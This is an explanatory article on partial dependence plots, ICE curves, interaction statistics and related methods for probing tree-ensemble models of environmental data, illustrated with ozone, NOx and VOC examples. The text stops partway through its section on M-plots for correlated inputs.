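# Partial dependence and surrogate sensitivity analysis of black-box environmental models

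## Models fitted to environmental data, and what it means to probe them

Analysts use partial dependence and surrogate sensitivity analysis to study a fitted statistical model by changing its inputs and recording how its predictions change. In a typical case, an analyst has a table of air-quality measurements with one row per hour, and fits a model that predicts ozone concentration from the other pollutants, the time of day and the location. The analyst then lowers one pollutant in every row, runs the model again and treats the change in predicted ozone as a sensitivity. Partial dependence is the average prediction over all the rows when one input, or a pair, is set to a chosen value. Surrogate sensitivity analysis is the broader practice of perturbing a fitted model in place of the system behind the data, whether that system is the atmosphere or a computer simulation of it.

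The practice is common across the environmental sciences. In *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) counted 285 publications in that field by the end of 2023 that used explainable AI, the collective name for methods that make complex models easier to understand. They liken partial dependence to the sensitivity analysis already familiar to Earth scientists. Maier, Taghikhah and colleagues, in *How much X is in XAI*, similarly note that many of the new methods closely resemble older ways of examining models in hydrology. Ecologists fit machine-learning models to records of where species occur, and Ryo, Angelov and colleagues observe that the accuracy of these models has risen steadily while their interpretability has not always kept pace. In soil science, Wadoux and Molnar (2022), in *Beyond prediction*, cite earlier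 studies that used partial dependence and apply it themselves to maps of organic carbon in French topsoil. Jerome Friedman's 2001 paper introducing the partial dependence plot has more than 26,000 citations, according to slides by the statistician Joshua Loftus, but many of them must be for gradient boosting, which the paper also introduced.

### What a regression model estimates

Statisticians call the column they want to predict the response, Y, and the remaining columns the inputs, X, which ecologists tend to call predictors and soil scientists covariates. Wadoux and Molnar write Y = f(X) + ε, where f is an unknown function and ε is a random error, the part of Y that the inputs do not determine. Fitting a model means finding a function that makes the average squared difference between response and prediction small.

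The choice of squared error settles what the model is an estimate of. Take all the hours that share one combination of input values x, and suppose the model gives every one of them the same prediction c. The expected squared error is then

E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)²

The analyst controls only the last term, which is zero when c equals the average response at x. If three hours had identical inputs and ozone of 40, 50 and 90 parts per billion (ppb), the best prediction is 60 ppb, although ozone was not at that level in any of the three hours. Choosing c this way at every x gives the conditional mean surface, E[Y | X = x], the average response at each combination of input values. Zheng (2026), in *A Machine Learning–Based Surrogate EKMA Framework for Diagnosing Urban Ozone Formation Regimes*, describes a random forest of Los Angeles ozone as an estimate of a conditional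 mean.

This surface depends on which inputs the model includes as well as on the world. If the table has no temperature column, the surface averages over hot and cool hours that share the same x. Adding temperature gives a different surface, and both are correct. A sensitivity read from either surface is therefore conditional on the inputs used to fit it.

Environmental datasets seldom contain two rows with exactly the same inputs, so a fitting algorithm has to pool similar rows. The way it pools them determines the shape of the fitted surface.

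### Trees, forests and boosting

A regression tree divides the rows of a table into groups. Suppose that in six hourly records the concentration of nitrogen dioxide (NO2) was 5, 8, 12, 25, 30 and 40 ppb, and that ozone was 62, 58, 60, 35, 30 and 25 ppb. The average ozone is 45 ppb, and the squared deviations from it add up to 1,408. The algorithm tries every possible cut point on every input, computes the average response on each side, and keeps the cut that leaves the smallest sum of squared deviations from those averages. Here the best cut is between 12 and 25 ppb of NO2, which gives ozone averages of 60 and 30 ppb and reduces the sum of squares to 58. The algorithm then cuts each side in the same way until the groups, called leaves, reach a minimum size or meet some other stopping rule. To predict ozone for a new hour, the tree follows the cuts down to a leaf and returns the average ozone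 of the rows in it.

The resulting surface is a set of flat steps. With the cut placed midway, at 18.5 ppb, the tree predicts 60 for an hour with 18 ppb of NO2 and 30 for an hour with 19. It also predicts 30 at 100 ppb, although no row is near that value. Statisticians use the term "support" for the region of input combinations that the data cover. Outside the support, a tree still returns a leaf average, with no warning to the user. Trees also produce interactions without the user specifying them. If the algorithm cuts on temperature only among hours with low NO2, the effect of temperature on the prediction depends on NO2.

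A single tree is unstable because removing a few rows of data may move the first split, and with it every split below. Tree ensembles reduce this instability by combining many trees. In *Machine learning and deep learning*, a review for ecologists, Pichler and Hartig (2023) explain the two main ways to combine them.

The random forest grows its trees independently. For each tree the algorithm draws a new table of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some rows appear more than once and about 37 percent do not appear at all. At each cut it considers only a random subset of the inputs. The forest's prediction is the average over all the trees, usually several hundred. The random subsets look wasteful until one writes down the variance of that average. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

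ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

Growing more trees shrinks only the second term. Withholding inputs at random makes the trees less alike, which lowers ρ and so shrinks the first term. It also affects later probing of the model. Traffic emits carbon monoxide (CO) along with nitrogen oxides, so the two rise and fall together, and when the random subset leaves out NO2, the algorithm may cut on CO instead. The forest then spreads the dependence over both inputs, though it may belong to only one of them.

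Boosting grows its trees in sequence, each one fitted to the errors of those before it:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν hₘ(x)

Here Fₘ is the model after m trees, hₘ is the newest tree, and ν is a small number, often 0.1 or less, that limits how much any one tree can contribute. In the six-hour example the starting prediction is 45 for every hour, which leaves errors of +17, +13, +15, −10, −15 and −20. A tree with one cut, fitted to these errors, has leaves at +15 and −15. With ν = 0.1 the predictions move to 46.5 for the hours with low NO2 and 43.5 for the others, and the next tree fits the errors that remain. After enough rounds the model fits noise as well as signal, so analysts choose the number of trees, their depth and ν by testing on records held out of the fitting. Pichler and Hartig note that boosted trees have many such settings and random forests have few. They also note that both methods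 suit tabular data and work better than deep neural networks on small datasets, which largely explains their popularity among people whose data come from field stations and soil pits.

### Why people call the result a black box

Anyone who has a tree ensemble can print every cut in every tree, but nobody can look at 500 trees with hundreds of leaves each and see how their average prediction changes as NO2 rises. An ensemble has no equivalent of a linear regression's coefficients, which give the sensitivity to each input directly. Huang and colleagues use "black box" in this sense, for a model so complex that people find it hard to interpret. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) uses the term more strictly, for a setting where the interpreter can query the model but cannot access its internal structure, as when a company offers predictions but keeps the code private.

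Either way, the remedy is to submit inputs and read off the predictions. Each query takes very little computation, and the analyst can make as many as they like. The model will return a prediction even for combinations of conditions that no instrument has recorded.

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) begins by treating nature itself as a black box that takes in inputs and produces a response. The fitted model approximates that process from a finite sample of its inputs and outputs, so querying the model gives direct knowledge of the approximation and, at best, indirect knowledge of nature. In a later talk, *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, Zhao (2024) listed "Explaining a machine" and "Explaining the real world" as separate problems.

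### Ozone and its precursors

Ground-level ozone shows how different those problems can be. This harmful pollutant forms in sunlight from nitrogen oxides (NOx, meaning NO and NO2), which come mostly from combustion, and volatile organic compounds (VOC), which come from fuels, solvents and vegetation. Sillman (2003) describes the steps in *Tropospheric Ozone, Smog and Ozone-NOx-VOC Sensitivity*. A hydroxyl radical attacks a VOC molecule, the products convert NO to NO2, and sunlight splits the NO2, releasing an oxygen atom that joins an oxygen molecule to make ozone. Where NOx is scarce relative to VOC, the supply of NO limits ozone formation, so cutting NOx lowers ozone. Chemists call this regime NOx-limited. Where NOx is plentiful, NO2 removes hydroxyl radicals by turning them into nitric acid. Cutting NOx then leaves more radicals to attack VOC, and ozone rises, while cutting VOC lowers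 it. Stockwell, Coggon and colleagues (2025) also call this VOC-limited regime NOx-saturated in *Urban ozone formation and sensitivities to volatile chemical products*. An ozone isopleth diagram, also called an EKMA diagram after the Empirical Kinetic Modeling Approach, plots contours of peak ozone against NOx and VOC, with a ridge between the two regimes. The contours come from running a chemical model many times with different emissions or starting concentrations, and Sillman warns that the position of the ridge shifts with the assumptions behind the runs. The regime in one place can also change. The National Research Council's *Ozone-Forming Potential of Reformulated Gasoline* (1999) describes simulations in which city air typically starts the day VOC-limited and moves towards NOx limitation as it ages.

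A faster reaction makes measurements harder to interpret. NO from fresh exhaust destroys ozone and makes NO2 (NO + O3 → NO2 + O2). By day, sunlight splits the NO2 and ozone re-forms, so the two processes roughly balance. At night, and close to large sources of NO, ozone stays low. A monitor beside a busy road after dark will therefore record high NO2 and low ozone, regardless of how an emissions cut would affect ozone the next afternoon. Ozone also depends on several poorly observed precursors, which Hickman, Kelp and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Tropospheric Ozone Research*, name as one of the field's particular difficulties.

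### One plot, three questions

Suppose an analyst fits a random forest to a few years of hourly data and plots predicted ozone against NO2, and the curve slopes down. People interpret such a plot in three ways.

Probing a model can show how much its prediction changes when NO2 in a record changes and the other inputs stay the same. Loftus phrases this question as "What does this model do with xj?" Querying the model gives an exact answer without any assumptions about the atmosphere, and the answer is as valid for a poor model as for a good one.

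Another statement is about the data, namely that hours with more NO2 tend to have less ozone. It describes E[Y | X₁ = x₁], the average response among records where the input has the value x₁. This comparison does not hold the other inputs fixed. Hours with high NO2 also have more CO, and more of them fall at night.

The third is a statement about the world, that ozone would rise if someone lowered NO2. Zhao and Hastie write the expected outcome of such a change as E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)], in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, where "do" means that an intervention sets the input to x₁.

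A small calculation separates the first two. Let the fitted model be

ozone = 80 − NO2 − 20 × CO

with ozone and NO2 in ppb and CO in parts per million, and suppose that hours with 10 ppb more NO2 have, on average, 0.2 parts per million more CO. Raising NO2 by 10 in a query, with CO fixed, lowers the prediction by 10 ppb. Comparing actual hours that differ by 10 ppb of NO2 gives a difference of 14, because the CO comes along.

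Neither figure is the effect of a policy. A city that restricts traffic lowers NO2, CO and some VOC together, and the effect on ozone depends on the chemical regime. Part of the association also comes from the reaction of NO with ozone, which uses up ozone and produces NO2. Zhao and Hastie illustrate the difference between prediction and intervention with a teacher who regresses hours of study on grades. The teacher can make fair guesses about who has worked, but adding points to a student's grade will not change how long the student studied.

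For some inputs, changing the value in the model corresponds to no possible intervention in the real world. The European Geosciences Union blog post *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods* (2026) notes that latitude and longitude may help a flood model encode broad regional patterns without representing any direct physical control on flooding. An analyst can shift a river catchment 100 kilometres east in the model and get a definite change in the predicted flood, but this result describes only the model, because a real catchment cannot be moved.

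The same distinctions apply to the variable importance rankings that often accompany these plots. Following a 2002 paper by Jiang and Owen, Zhao and Hastie separate an input's impact on the fitted function, its contribution to predictive accuracy, and the effect of intervening on it. They hold that only the last concerns science rather than prediction.

The gap between a fitted model's response and that of the system it represents is narrower for an emulator, a fast statistical model fitted to runs of a simulator, because the analyst can vary the simulator's inputs independently. Inputs in field data may not vary independently, and the fitted and real responses can differ even in sign. In a NOx-limited district, hours with more NO2 may well have less ozone, because fresh exhaust destroys ozone near the road and at night. A random forest fitted to those hours would reproduce the downward slope,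 even though cutting NOx emissions would lower the afternoon ozone peak.

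## Partial dependence on one input and on a pair of inputs

To plot a forest's predicted ozone against NO2, an analyst has to settle what happens to the other inputs, because the forest needs a value for each of them. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed averaging over them. Let s be a value chosen for the input on the horizontal axis, and let C be all the remaining inputs. The partial dependence of a fitted function f at s is

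PD(s) = E[f(s, C)]

The expectation runs over the distribution of C in the whole population, and not only among the cases whose plotted input is close to s. From a table of n records the analyst estimates it as

PD(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(s, cᵢ)

where cᵢ holds the values of the other inputs in record i. The formulas also serve for a pair of inputs if s stands for two values.

The analyst picks a grid of NO2 values, say 20 of them between the lowest and the highest in the table. The program writes the first grid value into the NO2 column of every row, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on the altered table and averages the predictions. It does the same for the other 19 values and joins the averages with a line. Once the model is fitted, PD depends only on the fitted function and the input columns, not on the ozone measurements.

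### Computing cost

Each point on the curve takes one prediction per record, so 1,000 records and 20 grid values need 20,000 predictions. A pair of inputs on a 20 by 20 grid needs 400,000, and plotting all 45 pairs of ten inputs needs 18 million. That is manageable for data from one field campaign, but hourly records from fifty stations over ten years give more than four million rows, and a single 20-point curve then needs almost 90 million predictions.

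The simplest way to reduce the computation is to average over a random sample of the records. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, measured how much accuracy this loses. They fitted boosted trees to 96 benchmark data sets, split each model into components based on partial dependence and computed the size of the leading ones. Using 50 records instead of the full table changed some of these sizes by more than 30 percent in 18 of the data sets, and using 100 records did so in 9. They advise computing the curve with about 100 records and again with about 200, and enlarging the sample if the two curves disagree.

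FastPD, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues, computes exact partial dependence for tree ensembles with far less work than brute force. Each leaf of a tree is a box in the space of inputs, with a lower and an upper bound on every input. A leaf contributes to PD(s) only if s lies within its bounds, and its contribution is the leaf's value times the share of records whose other inputs fall inside the box. That share is the same for every grid value within the bounds, so FastPD computes it once and reuses it. FastPD's running time grows with the number of records plus the number of grid points, whereas brute force's grows with their product.

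Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, save more time by doing the counting separately for each path from the root of a tree to a leaf. They tested this by computing PD at five values of every input for a model of 100 trees, on a table of 472,432 card transactions with 397 inputs. Brute force in scikit-learn, a Python library that many analysts use for these plots, took 58.5 minutes. FastPD, which they had extended for this test, took 99 seconds, and Woodelf++ took 14.5 seconds. For every pair of inputs on a 5 by 5 grid, they estimated that scikit-learn would take 35 days, compared with 130 seconds for FastPD and 19 seconds for Woodelf++. The trees in this test were at most six cuts deep. Both algorithms can take twice as long with each further level, so the gain over brute force should be smaller for random forests, whose trees are usually much deeper than boosted ones.

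Fast algorithms also remove the need to guess a grid. A tree ensemble's prediction changes only where the input crosses one of the model's cut points, so evaluating the curve at every cut point captures all of it. Wettenstein and colleagues call this a full PDP. For the transaction amount in their data, 66 cut points reproduced the curve exactly, while 100 evenly spaced values still missed some of its jumps. On an environmental plot, a coarse grid could miss a narrow spike, which is often a sign that the model has fitted noise.

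### Friedman's weighted traversal

Friedman's paper also contains a shortcut for trees that uses only what the fitted tree stores. To find PD at s, the algorithm starts at the root with a weight of 1. At a cut on the plotted input, it follows the branch that s belongs to and keeps the weight. At a cut on any other input, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight on each by the fraction of training records that went that way. The result is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches.

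The shortcut is very fast. In Wettenstein and colleagues' test it took scikit-learn 3.3 seconds, against 58.5 minutes by brute force. It does not always give the same answer, however, as a small example shows. Take ten hours, five with low NO2 and five with high. Four of the five low-NO2 hours also have low CO, and four of the five high-NO2 hours also have high CO. A tree predicts the following ozone levels:

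| | Low CO | High CO |
|---|---|---|
| Low NO2 | 60 ppb | 50 ppb |
| High NO2 | 40 ppb | 30 ppb |

Half of the ten hours have low CO, so brute force gives 55 ppb at low NO2 and 35 ppb at high NO2, a fall of 20 ppb. If the tree cuts on NO2 first and then on CO, the traversal for low NO2 enters the low-NO2 branch, where four of the five training hours had low CO, and returns 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 ppb. For high NO2 it returns 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 30 = 32 ppb. The fall is 26 ppb because the CO weights differ between the two branches, so it includes part of the effect of CO. A tree that cuts on CO first and then on NO2 can make the same predictions, but all ten hours reach its CO cut, so the weights are one half each and the traversal returns a fall of 20 ppb.

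The shortcut can therefore give different curves for two models that behave identically. Liu and colleagues prove this for path-dependent TreeSHAP, a popular method that uses the same weights to divide a prediction among its inputs, and they show that a larger sample need not remove the error. In 33 of their 96 data sets, the sizes of components from the traversal differed from the exact ones by more than 30 percent. In a model of personal income, the exact method showed a small positive effect of prime working age for husbands, but the traversal showed none.

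Few users choose between the methods deliberately. According to the scikit-learn user guide's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, the library calls the traversal "recursion" and uses it by default for the tree models that support it. Other models get the "brute" method. In R, according to the web page *Partial Dependence Trees*, the package gbm uses the traversal, and pdp uses it by default for the tree models it covers. The traversal also averages over the training records even if the analyst supplies a different table, because the weights come from the fitting. An environmental paper that reports a PD curve from correlated pollutants should name the method, and an analyst who wants the quantity in the formula above should use brute force or an exact tree algorithm.

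### When the average is exact and when it cancels

PD recovers part of the fitted function exactly in two cases. Suppose the model is additive in the plotted input, f(s, c) = g(s) + h(c). Averaging over the records gives

PD(s) = g(s) + mean of h

so the curve has the shape of g and only its height is arbitrary. If the model is multiplicative, f(s, c) = g(s) × h(c), the average is g(s) times the mean of h, and the curve has the shape of g up to a constant factor. Zhao and Hastie describe this recovery as the property that motivated PD in the first place. It holds even if the inputs are correlated, because the average at every s runs over the same records.

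The constant factor needs some care, since nothing prevents it from being zero or negative. A negative factor turns the curve upside down, and a factor of zero flattens it. The following function has a product in it with a factor of exactly that kind. Let N be the concentration of NOx and V that of VOC, in ppb, and let the fitted model be

f(N, V) = 40 + 0.05 N (V − 20)

This model crudely reproduces the two ozone regimes, though it is not real chemistry. When V is below 20, more NOx lowers the predicted ozone, and when V is above 20, more NOx raises it. For a table of four records, the model predicts 35 ppb at (N, V) = (10, 10), 30 ppb at (20, 10), 45 ppb at (10, 30) and 50 ppb at (20, 30).

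To find PD at N = 10, the program sets N to 10 in all four records. Two of them have V = 10 and return 35, the other two have V = 30 and return 45, and the average is 40. At N = 20 the predictions are 30, 30, 50 and 50, and the average is again 40. The PD curve for N is flat at 40 ppb at every value of N because V − 20 averages zero over the table. Changing N from 10 to 20 moves all four predictions by 5 ppb, but someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the model does not use NOx. The average of N is 15, so PD(V) = 40 + 0.75 (V − 20), which rises from 32.5 at V = 10 to 47.5 at V = 30.

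Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, works out the general case for a linear model with a product term,

f = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₁X₂

Here the PD curve for X₂ is a straight line with slope β₂ + β₃ × (mean of X₁). The ozone function, 40 − N + 0.05 NV, has this form. Its PD slope for N is −1 + 0.05 × (mean of V), which is zero only because V averages 20. If three of the four records had V = 30, the mean would be 25 and the slope +0.25. If three had V = 10, the slope would be −0.25. The same fitted function can thus give a rising, flat or falling curve, depending on how many monitors are in each kind of district.

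Grömping also compares the PD curve of the correct model with that of a model that wrongly omits the product term, and in the example the two curves coincide. The same happens with the four ozone records. An additive model fitted to them by least squares is 40 + 0.75 (V − 20), which has no NOx term, yet its PD curves for N and V are identical to those of f. Nobody could therefore use one-input PD plots to tell f, which has two opposing NOx regimes, from a model without NOx.

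### ICE curves

The remedy is to draw the curves before averaging them. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is the prediction for one record as one input varies,

ICEᵢ(s) = f(s, cᵢ)

and the PD curve is the average of the n ICE curves. Brute force computes all of these values anyway, so the extra plot costs nothing. Friedman had already suggested looking at such curves for a few randomly chosen records, to judge how far the average could be trusted. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, turned the idea into a plot with one line per record.

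In the four-record example, the two records with V = 10 have ICE curves for N that fall from 35 to 30, a slope of −0.5. The two with V = 30 have curves that rise from 45 to 50, a slope of +0.5. Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate the same cancellation on a larger scale with simulated data. The response is

Y = 0.2 X₁ − 5 X₂ + 10 X₂ × [1 if X₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0] + noise

with each input uniform between −1 and 1, so that the slope in X₂ is −5 for about half the records and +5 for the rest. They drew 1,000 records and fitted boosted trees. The PD curve for X₂ was nearly flat, and the ICE curves formed a cross.

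Real ICE plots are harder to read, because the curves start at different heights and the differences in height can swamp the differences in slope. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also draw centred ICE curves. Each curve has its own value at a baseline s₀ subtracted from it, usually the lowest value of the input in the data:

centred ICEᵢ(s) = f(s, cᵢ) − f(s₀, cᵢ)

Each centred curve starts at zero, and its height at s is the change in that record's prediction from the baseline. In the ozone example, with the baseline at N = 10, two curves end at −5 and two at +5. If the model is additive in the plotted input, every ICE curve has the same shape, so the centred curves lie on top of each other. Centred curves therefore provide a direct check on additivity, which a PD curve cannot.

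Goldstein and colleagues applied the plots to a random forest that predicts the median house price in census tracts around Boston. The PD curve for the age of the houses was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. The centred ICE curves spread apart until they differed by about 14 percent of the range of prices. Plots of each curve's estimated slope showed that hardly any curve changed below an age value of about 60, while above it some rose and some fell. To find the other input responsible, they coloured each line by whether the tract's houses had more or fewer rooms than the median. The lines for tracts with more rooms tended to rise with age and the others to fall. An analyst of an ozone model could likewise colour the NOx curves by VOC, temperature or hour of day.

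*VINE* (2019), a paper on displaying interactions, notes that when an ICE plot has many records, the lines overlap and hide the interesting ones. Plotting a random sample of the lines or averaging them within meaningful groups helps. For soil maps, Wadoux and Molnar suggest averaging the ICE curves within each area and comparing the averages to show regional differences in how the model responds. Each line also covers the whole grid although its record has only one observed value of the input, so much of the line may describe conditions that never occur with that record's other inputs, especially when inputs are correlated. Goldstein and colleagues mark the observed value with a dot, and the parts of a line far from its dot deserve less confidence.

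### Two inputs at once

If colouring points to a partner for the plotted input, the natural next plot has both on its axes. Joint PD is the average prediction when the program sets a pair of inputs to chosen values in every record,

PD(n, v) = (1/n_rec) Σᵢ f(n, v, cᵢ)

where n_rec is the number of records and cᵢ now holds everything except NOx and VOC. Analysts draw the result as a contour map or a perspective surface. Friedman did so for 13,317 garnets from the earth's mantle, with boosted trees that estimate a garnet's titanium oxide content from its other chemistry and its tectonic setting. Gallium and zirconium interacted strongly. When either was at its lowest values, the prediction hardly depended on the other, and the dependence grew as the first increased. Friedman's advice is to put together inputs that interact in complicated ways, since averaging over one of them would blur the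 effect of the other.

With many inputs there are too many pairs to inspect, and analysts want a number to rank them by. The usual one is the H-statistic of Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. If inputs j and k do not interact in the fitted model, and all the PD functions are centred so that they average zero over the data, then the joint PD is the sum of the two single ones. H² measures how far it departs from that sum:

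H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ²

with every PD evaluated at the observed values in record i. The numerator collects the part of the joint PD that the two single curves leave unexplained. The denominator is the whole variation of the joint PD.

The ozone function has only two inputs, so its joint PD is the function itself, and subtracting the mean of 40 centres it. The calculation for the four records, in ppb, is:

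| N, V | Joint PD, centred | PD of N, centred | PD of V, centred | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | −5 | 0 | −7.5 | +2.5 |
| 20, 10 | −10 | 0 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| 10, 30 | +5 | 0 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| 20, 30 | +10 | 0 | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| Sum of squares | 250 | 0 | 225 | 25 |

This gives H² = 25/250 = 0.1. NOx influences this model only through the interaction, but a reader who knows that the scale usually runs from 0 to 1 would call the interaction weak. The value is small because V alone accounts for 225 of the 250 units in the denominator. H² measures how much of the joint variation of N and V is interaction, whereas an analyst considering NOx controls wants to know how much of the influence of N is interaction, which here is all of it. If the function is changed to 40 + 0.05 (N − 15)(V − 20), the remainder column stays the same, but V no longer has an effect of its own and H² rises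 from 0.1 to 1.

Friedman and Popescu define a second version that measures the interaction between one input and all the others together. It divides the squared remainder by the variation of the complete model. With only two inputs, the calculation is the same and again gives 0.1. They also propose using that larger denominator for pairs, so that the result reflects how much the interaction contributes to the variation of the whole model. This addresses the opposite fault, a large H² for a pair that hardly matters. With the original denominator, two irrelevant inputs can have an H² close to 1 even if their joint PD varies by only 0.1 ppb, purely as an artefact of fitting.

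*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a test on simulated data with a known interaction between x₁ and x₂ and several inputs that had no effect on the response. For a boosted model tuned by cross-validation, H ranked the pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀) highest, though none of those four inputs appears in the true function. Friedman and Popescu recommend computing H only for inputs that already matter to the model, which would have screened out such pairs. Reporting the remainder in the units of the response also helps, because an air-quality scientist can judge it directly. In the ozone table, its root mean square is 2.5 ppb.

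A fitted model will usually contain some interaction even if the real system has none, because it partly fits the noise in the data. Friedman and Popescu therefore compare H with the values it takes when there is no true interaction. They fit a restricted model whose trees have a single cut each, so that no tree can combine two inputs. They shuffle this model's errors among the records and add them to its predictions to create an artificial data set with the same inputs and no true interaction. Then they fit the full model to many such data sets and compute H each time. If H from the real data is no larger than most of these values, it is not evidence of interaction. Strongly correlated inputs create a further problem, because the model can represent a curved effect of one input as an interaction between the two.

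Measuring the ICE curves themselves is another way to detect what H understates. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, take the standard deviation of each ICE curve along the grid and average it over the records. They prove that, for several classes of function, the standard deviation of the PD curve never exceeds this average. In the ozone example, on the grid N = 10 and 20, every ICE curve for N has a standard deviation of 3.5 ppb while the PD curve has zero, which shows that the individual effects cancel when averaged.

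Two related measures from the same paper work less well here. Palar and colleagues treat a large spread in the ICE standard deviations across records as a sign of interaction, but in this example the spread is zero because the rising and falling curves are equally steep. They also correlate each ICE curve with the PD curve, but the correlation with a flat curve is undefined. They anticipate this problem and advise against interpreting the correlations when the PD figure is below 0.5 percent of the ICE figure. For NOx in this model, the useful evidence is the gap between the ICE figure of 3.5 and the PD figure of 0, together with the ICE plot.

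### Three surfaces with the same axes

Analysts draw contour maps of predicted ozone against NOx and VOC in at least three ways, not all of which give a joint PD. These methods suit different questions and can produce different maps, but the caption "predicted ozone as a function of NOx and VOC" fits them all.

Joint PD sets NOx and VOC to the same pair of values in every record and averages the model's predictions. The map's value at N = 20 and V = 30 is the average prediction if every hour in the table had those concentrations but kept its own temperature, wind and time of day.

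A scaling surface keeps those differences. The program multiplies each record's own NOx by a factor a and its own VOC by a factor b, and averages:

S(a, b) = (1/n_rec) Σᵢ f(a Nᵢ, b Vᵢ, cᵢ)

The axes now show proportional changes, and the value at (1, 1) is the average prediction for the unaltered table. Emission controls are often specified this way, as a cut of 30 percent rather than a cut to 12 ppb, and so are the inputs to many of the chemical model runs behind an EKMA diagram. When a equals b, each hour also keeps its ratio of VOC to NOx, which is closely related to its chemical regime.

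For the four records above, S(a, b) = 40 + 15a(b − 1), which agrees with the joint PD at N = 15a and V = 20b. This agreement depends on the table being balanced. Suppose the table held only the hours (10, 10) and (20, 30), so that high NOx comes with high VOC. The predictions are 35 and 50, which average 42.5. Halving NOx in both hours changes them to 37.5 and 45, which average 41.25, so the scaling surface falls by 1.25 ppb. Joint PD at the average VOC of 20 ppb stays at 40 for every value of NOx. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because joint PD breaks the pairing of NOx with VOC. Scaling keeps the higher NOx in the VOC-rich hour, where the cut lowers ozone by 5 ppb, compared with a rise of 2.5 ppb in the other hour.

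The third map, a mean-input surface, needs no averaging of predictions. The analyst sets every input other than NOx and VOC to its mean in the table, c̄, and plots

M(n, v) = f(n, v, c̄)

Holding the other inputs fixed while varying the pair takes 400 predictions on a 20 by 20 grid, instead of 400,000 for the joint PD. In an additive model, f = g(n, v) + h(c), the resulting surface has the same shape as the joint PD. In other models the shapes can differ, because the surface shows the model's response at only one combination of the other inputs, and that combination may be unlike any hour on record.

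Suppose the table has a temperature column in which half the hours are at 10 °C and half at 30 °C, independently of NOx and VOC, and the model's trees cut on temperature at 25 °C. Above the cut, the prediction is 40 + 0.05 N (V − 20) as before, and below it the prediction is 40 whatever the NOx and VOC. Joint PD averages the two halves and gives 40 + 0.025 N (V − 20), which is 45 ppb at (20, 30). The mean temperature is 20 °C, which is below the cut, so the mean-input surface is flat at 40 ppb. If the trees cut at 15 °C instead, the mean would be above the cut and the mean-input surface would give 50 ppb at (20, 30). Moving the cut from 25 to 15 °C changes no prediction for any hour in the table and leaves the joint PD unchanged, but it changes the mean-input surface from showing no response to NOx and VOC to showing a response twice as strong as the average.

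The mean is an especially poor choice for inputs such as hour of day or wind direction. The average hour in a complete record is close to noon, and the average of winds from 350 and 10 degrees, both nearly northerly, is 180 degrees, a southerly. An analyst who wants the response under particular conditions can use the inputs from an observed hour, such as one on a hot, still afternoon in July. The result is an ICE surface for that hour, which the caption should identify.

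## Correlated inputs: partial dependence, M-plots and accumulated local effects

Partial dependence uses the individual records instead of an average hour, but it still creates unrealistic hours because it substitutes every grid value into every record. In hourly air-quality data, it may set NO2 to 2 ppb in a record from a winter rush hour with 1.5 ppm of CO, and to 60 ppb in a record from a windy Sunday with hardly any CO. NO2 and CO rise and fall together, so a monitor will rarely, if ever, record either combination.

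Strong correlation makes such records common. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Among real records with x₁ near 2, x₂ averages 1.6 and is below 0 in about 4 of every 1,000. When the program computes PD at x₁ = 2, half of the altered records have x₂ below 0. Separate histograms of the two inputs don't reveal these records, because each value occurs in the table and only the pairing is missing.

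### What a model returns where it has no data

A tree predicts a leaf average for these invented hours, as it does anywhere outside the support of the data, and the choice of leaf there can be almost arbitrary. Suppose half the hours in a table have 10 ppb of NO2, 0.2 ppm of CO and 60 ppb of ozone, and the other half have 40 ppb of NO2, 0.8 ppm of CO and 25 ppb of ozone. A cut on either NO2 or CO separates the two groups perfectly. The PD curve for NO2 falls by 35 ppb if the tree cuts on NO2 and is flat if it cuts on CO. A forest with equal numbers of both trees gives a fall of 17.5 ppb. All three models predict every hour in the table without error and differ only for combinations of NO2 and CO that never occurred.

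Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, show the same problem in less artificial data. They simulated 200 records scattered narrowly around the line x₂ = x₁, with a response of exactly x₁ + x₂², and fitted a tree with 100 leaves, about the size that cross-validation favoured. The PD curve for x₁ should have been straight, but its lower end was much too high because some altered records had low x₁ and high x₂, where there were no data and the tree overestimated the response. Apley and Zhu then added noise to the response and fitted neural networks to 50 simulated data sets. The networks predicted held-out records about as well as the noise allowed, yet many of their PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

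Grömping measured how large the errors in empty corners can be by fitting two random forests to 2,000 simulated records in which two inputs had a correlation of −0.9. The forests differed only in whether the algorithm considered one input or both at each cut. Each explained 95.3 percent of the variance in the training data, so the training fit gave no reason to prefer either one. On an even grid that included the empty corners, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with a noise variance of 4 in the simulation.

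### M-plots

One way to avoid the empty corners is to average only over records whose plotted input is already close to the chosen value. The result is the M-plot:

M(s) = E[f(X₁, C) | X₁ = s]

C again stands for the other inputs, and the formula differs from the PD formula only in the condition after the bar. To estimate M(s), the analyst takes the records with x₁ near s, sets x₁ to s in each and averages the predictions. Each record changes only slightly, so the model extrapolates very little.

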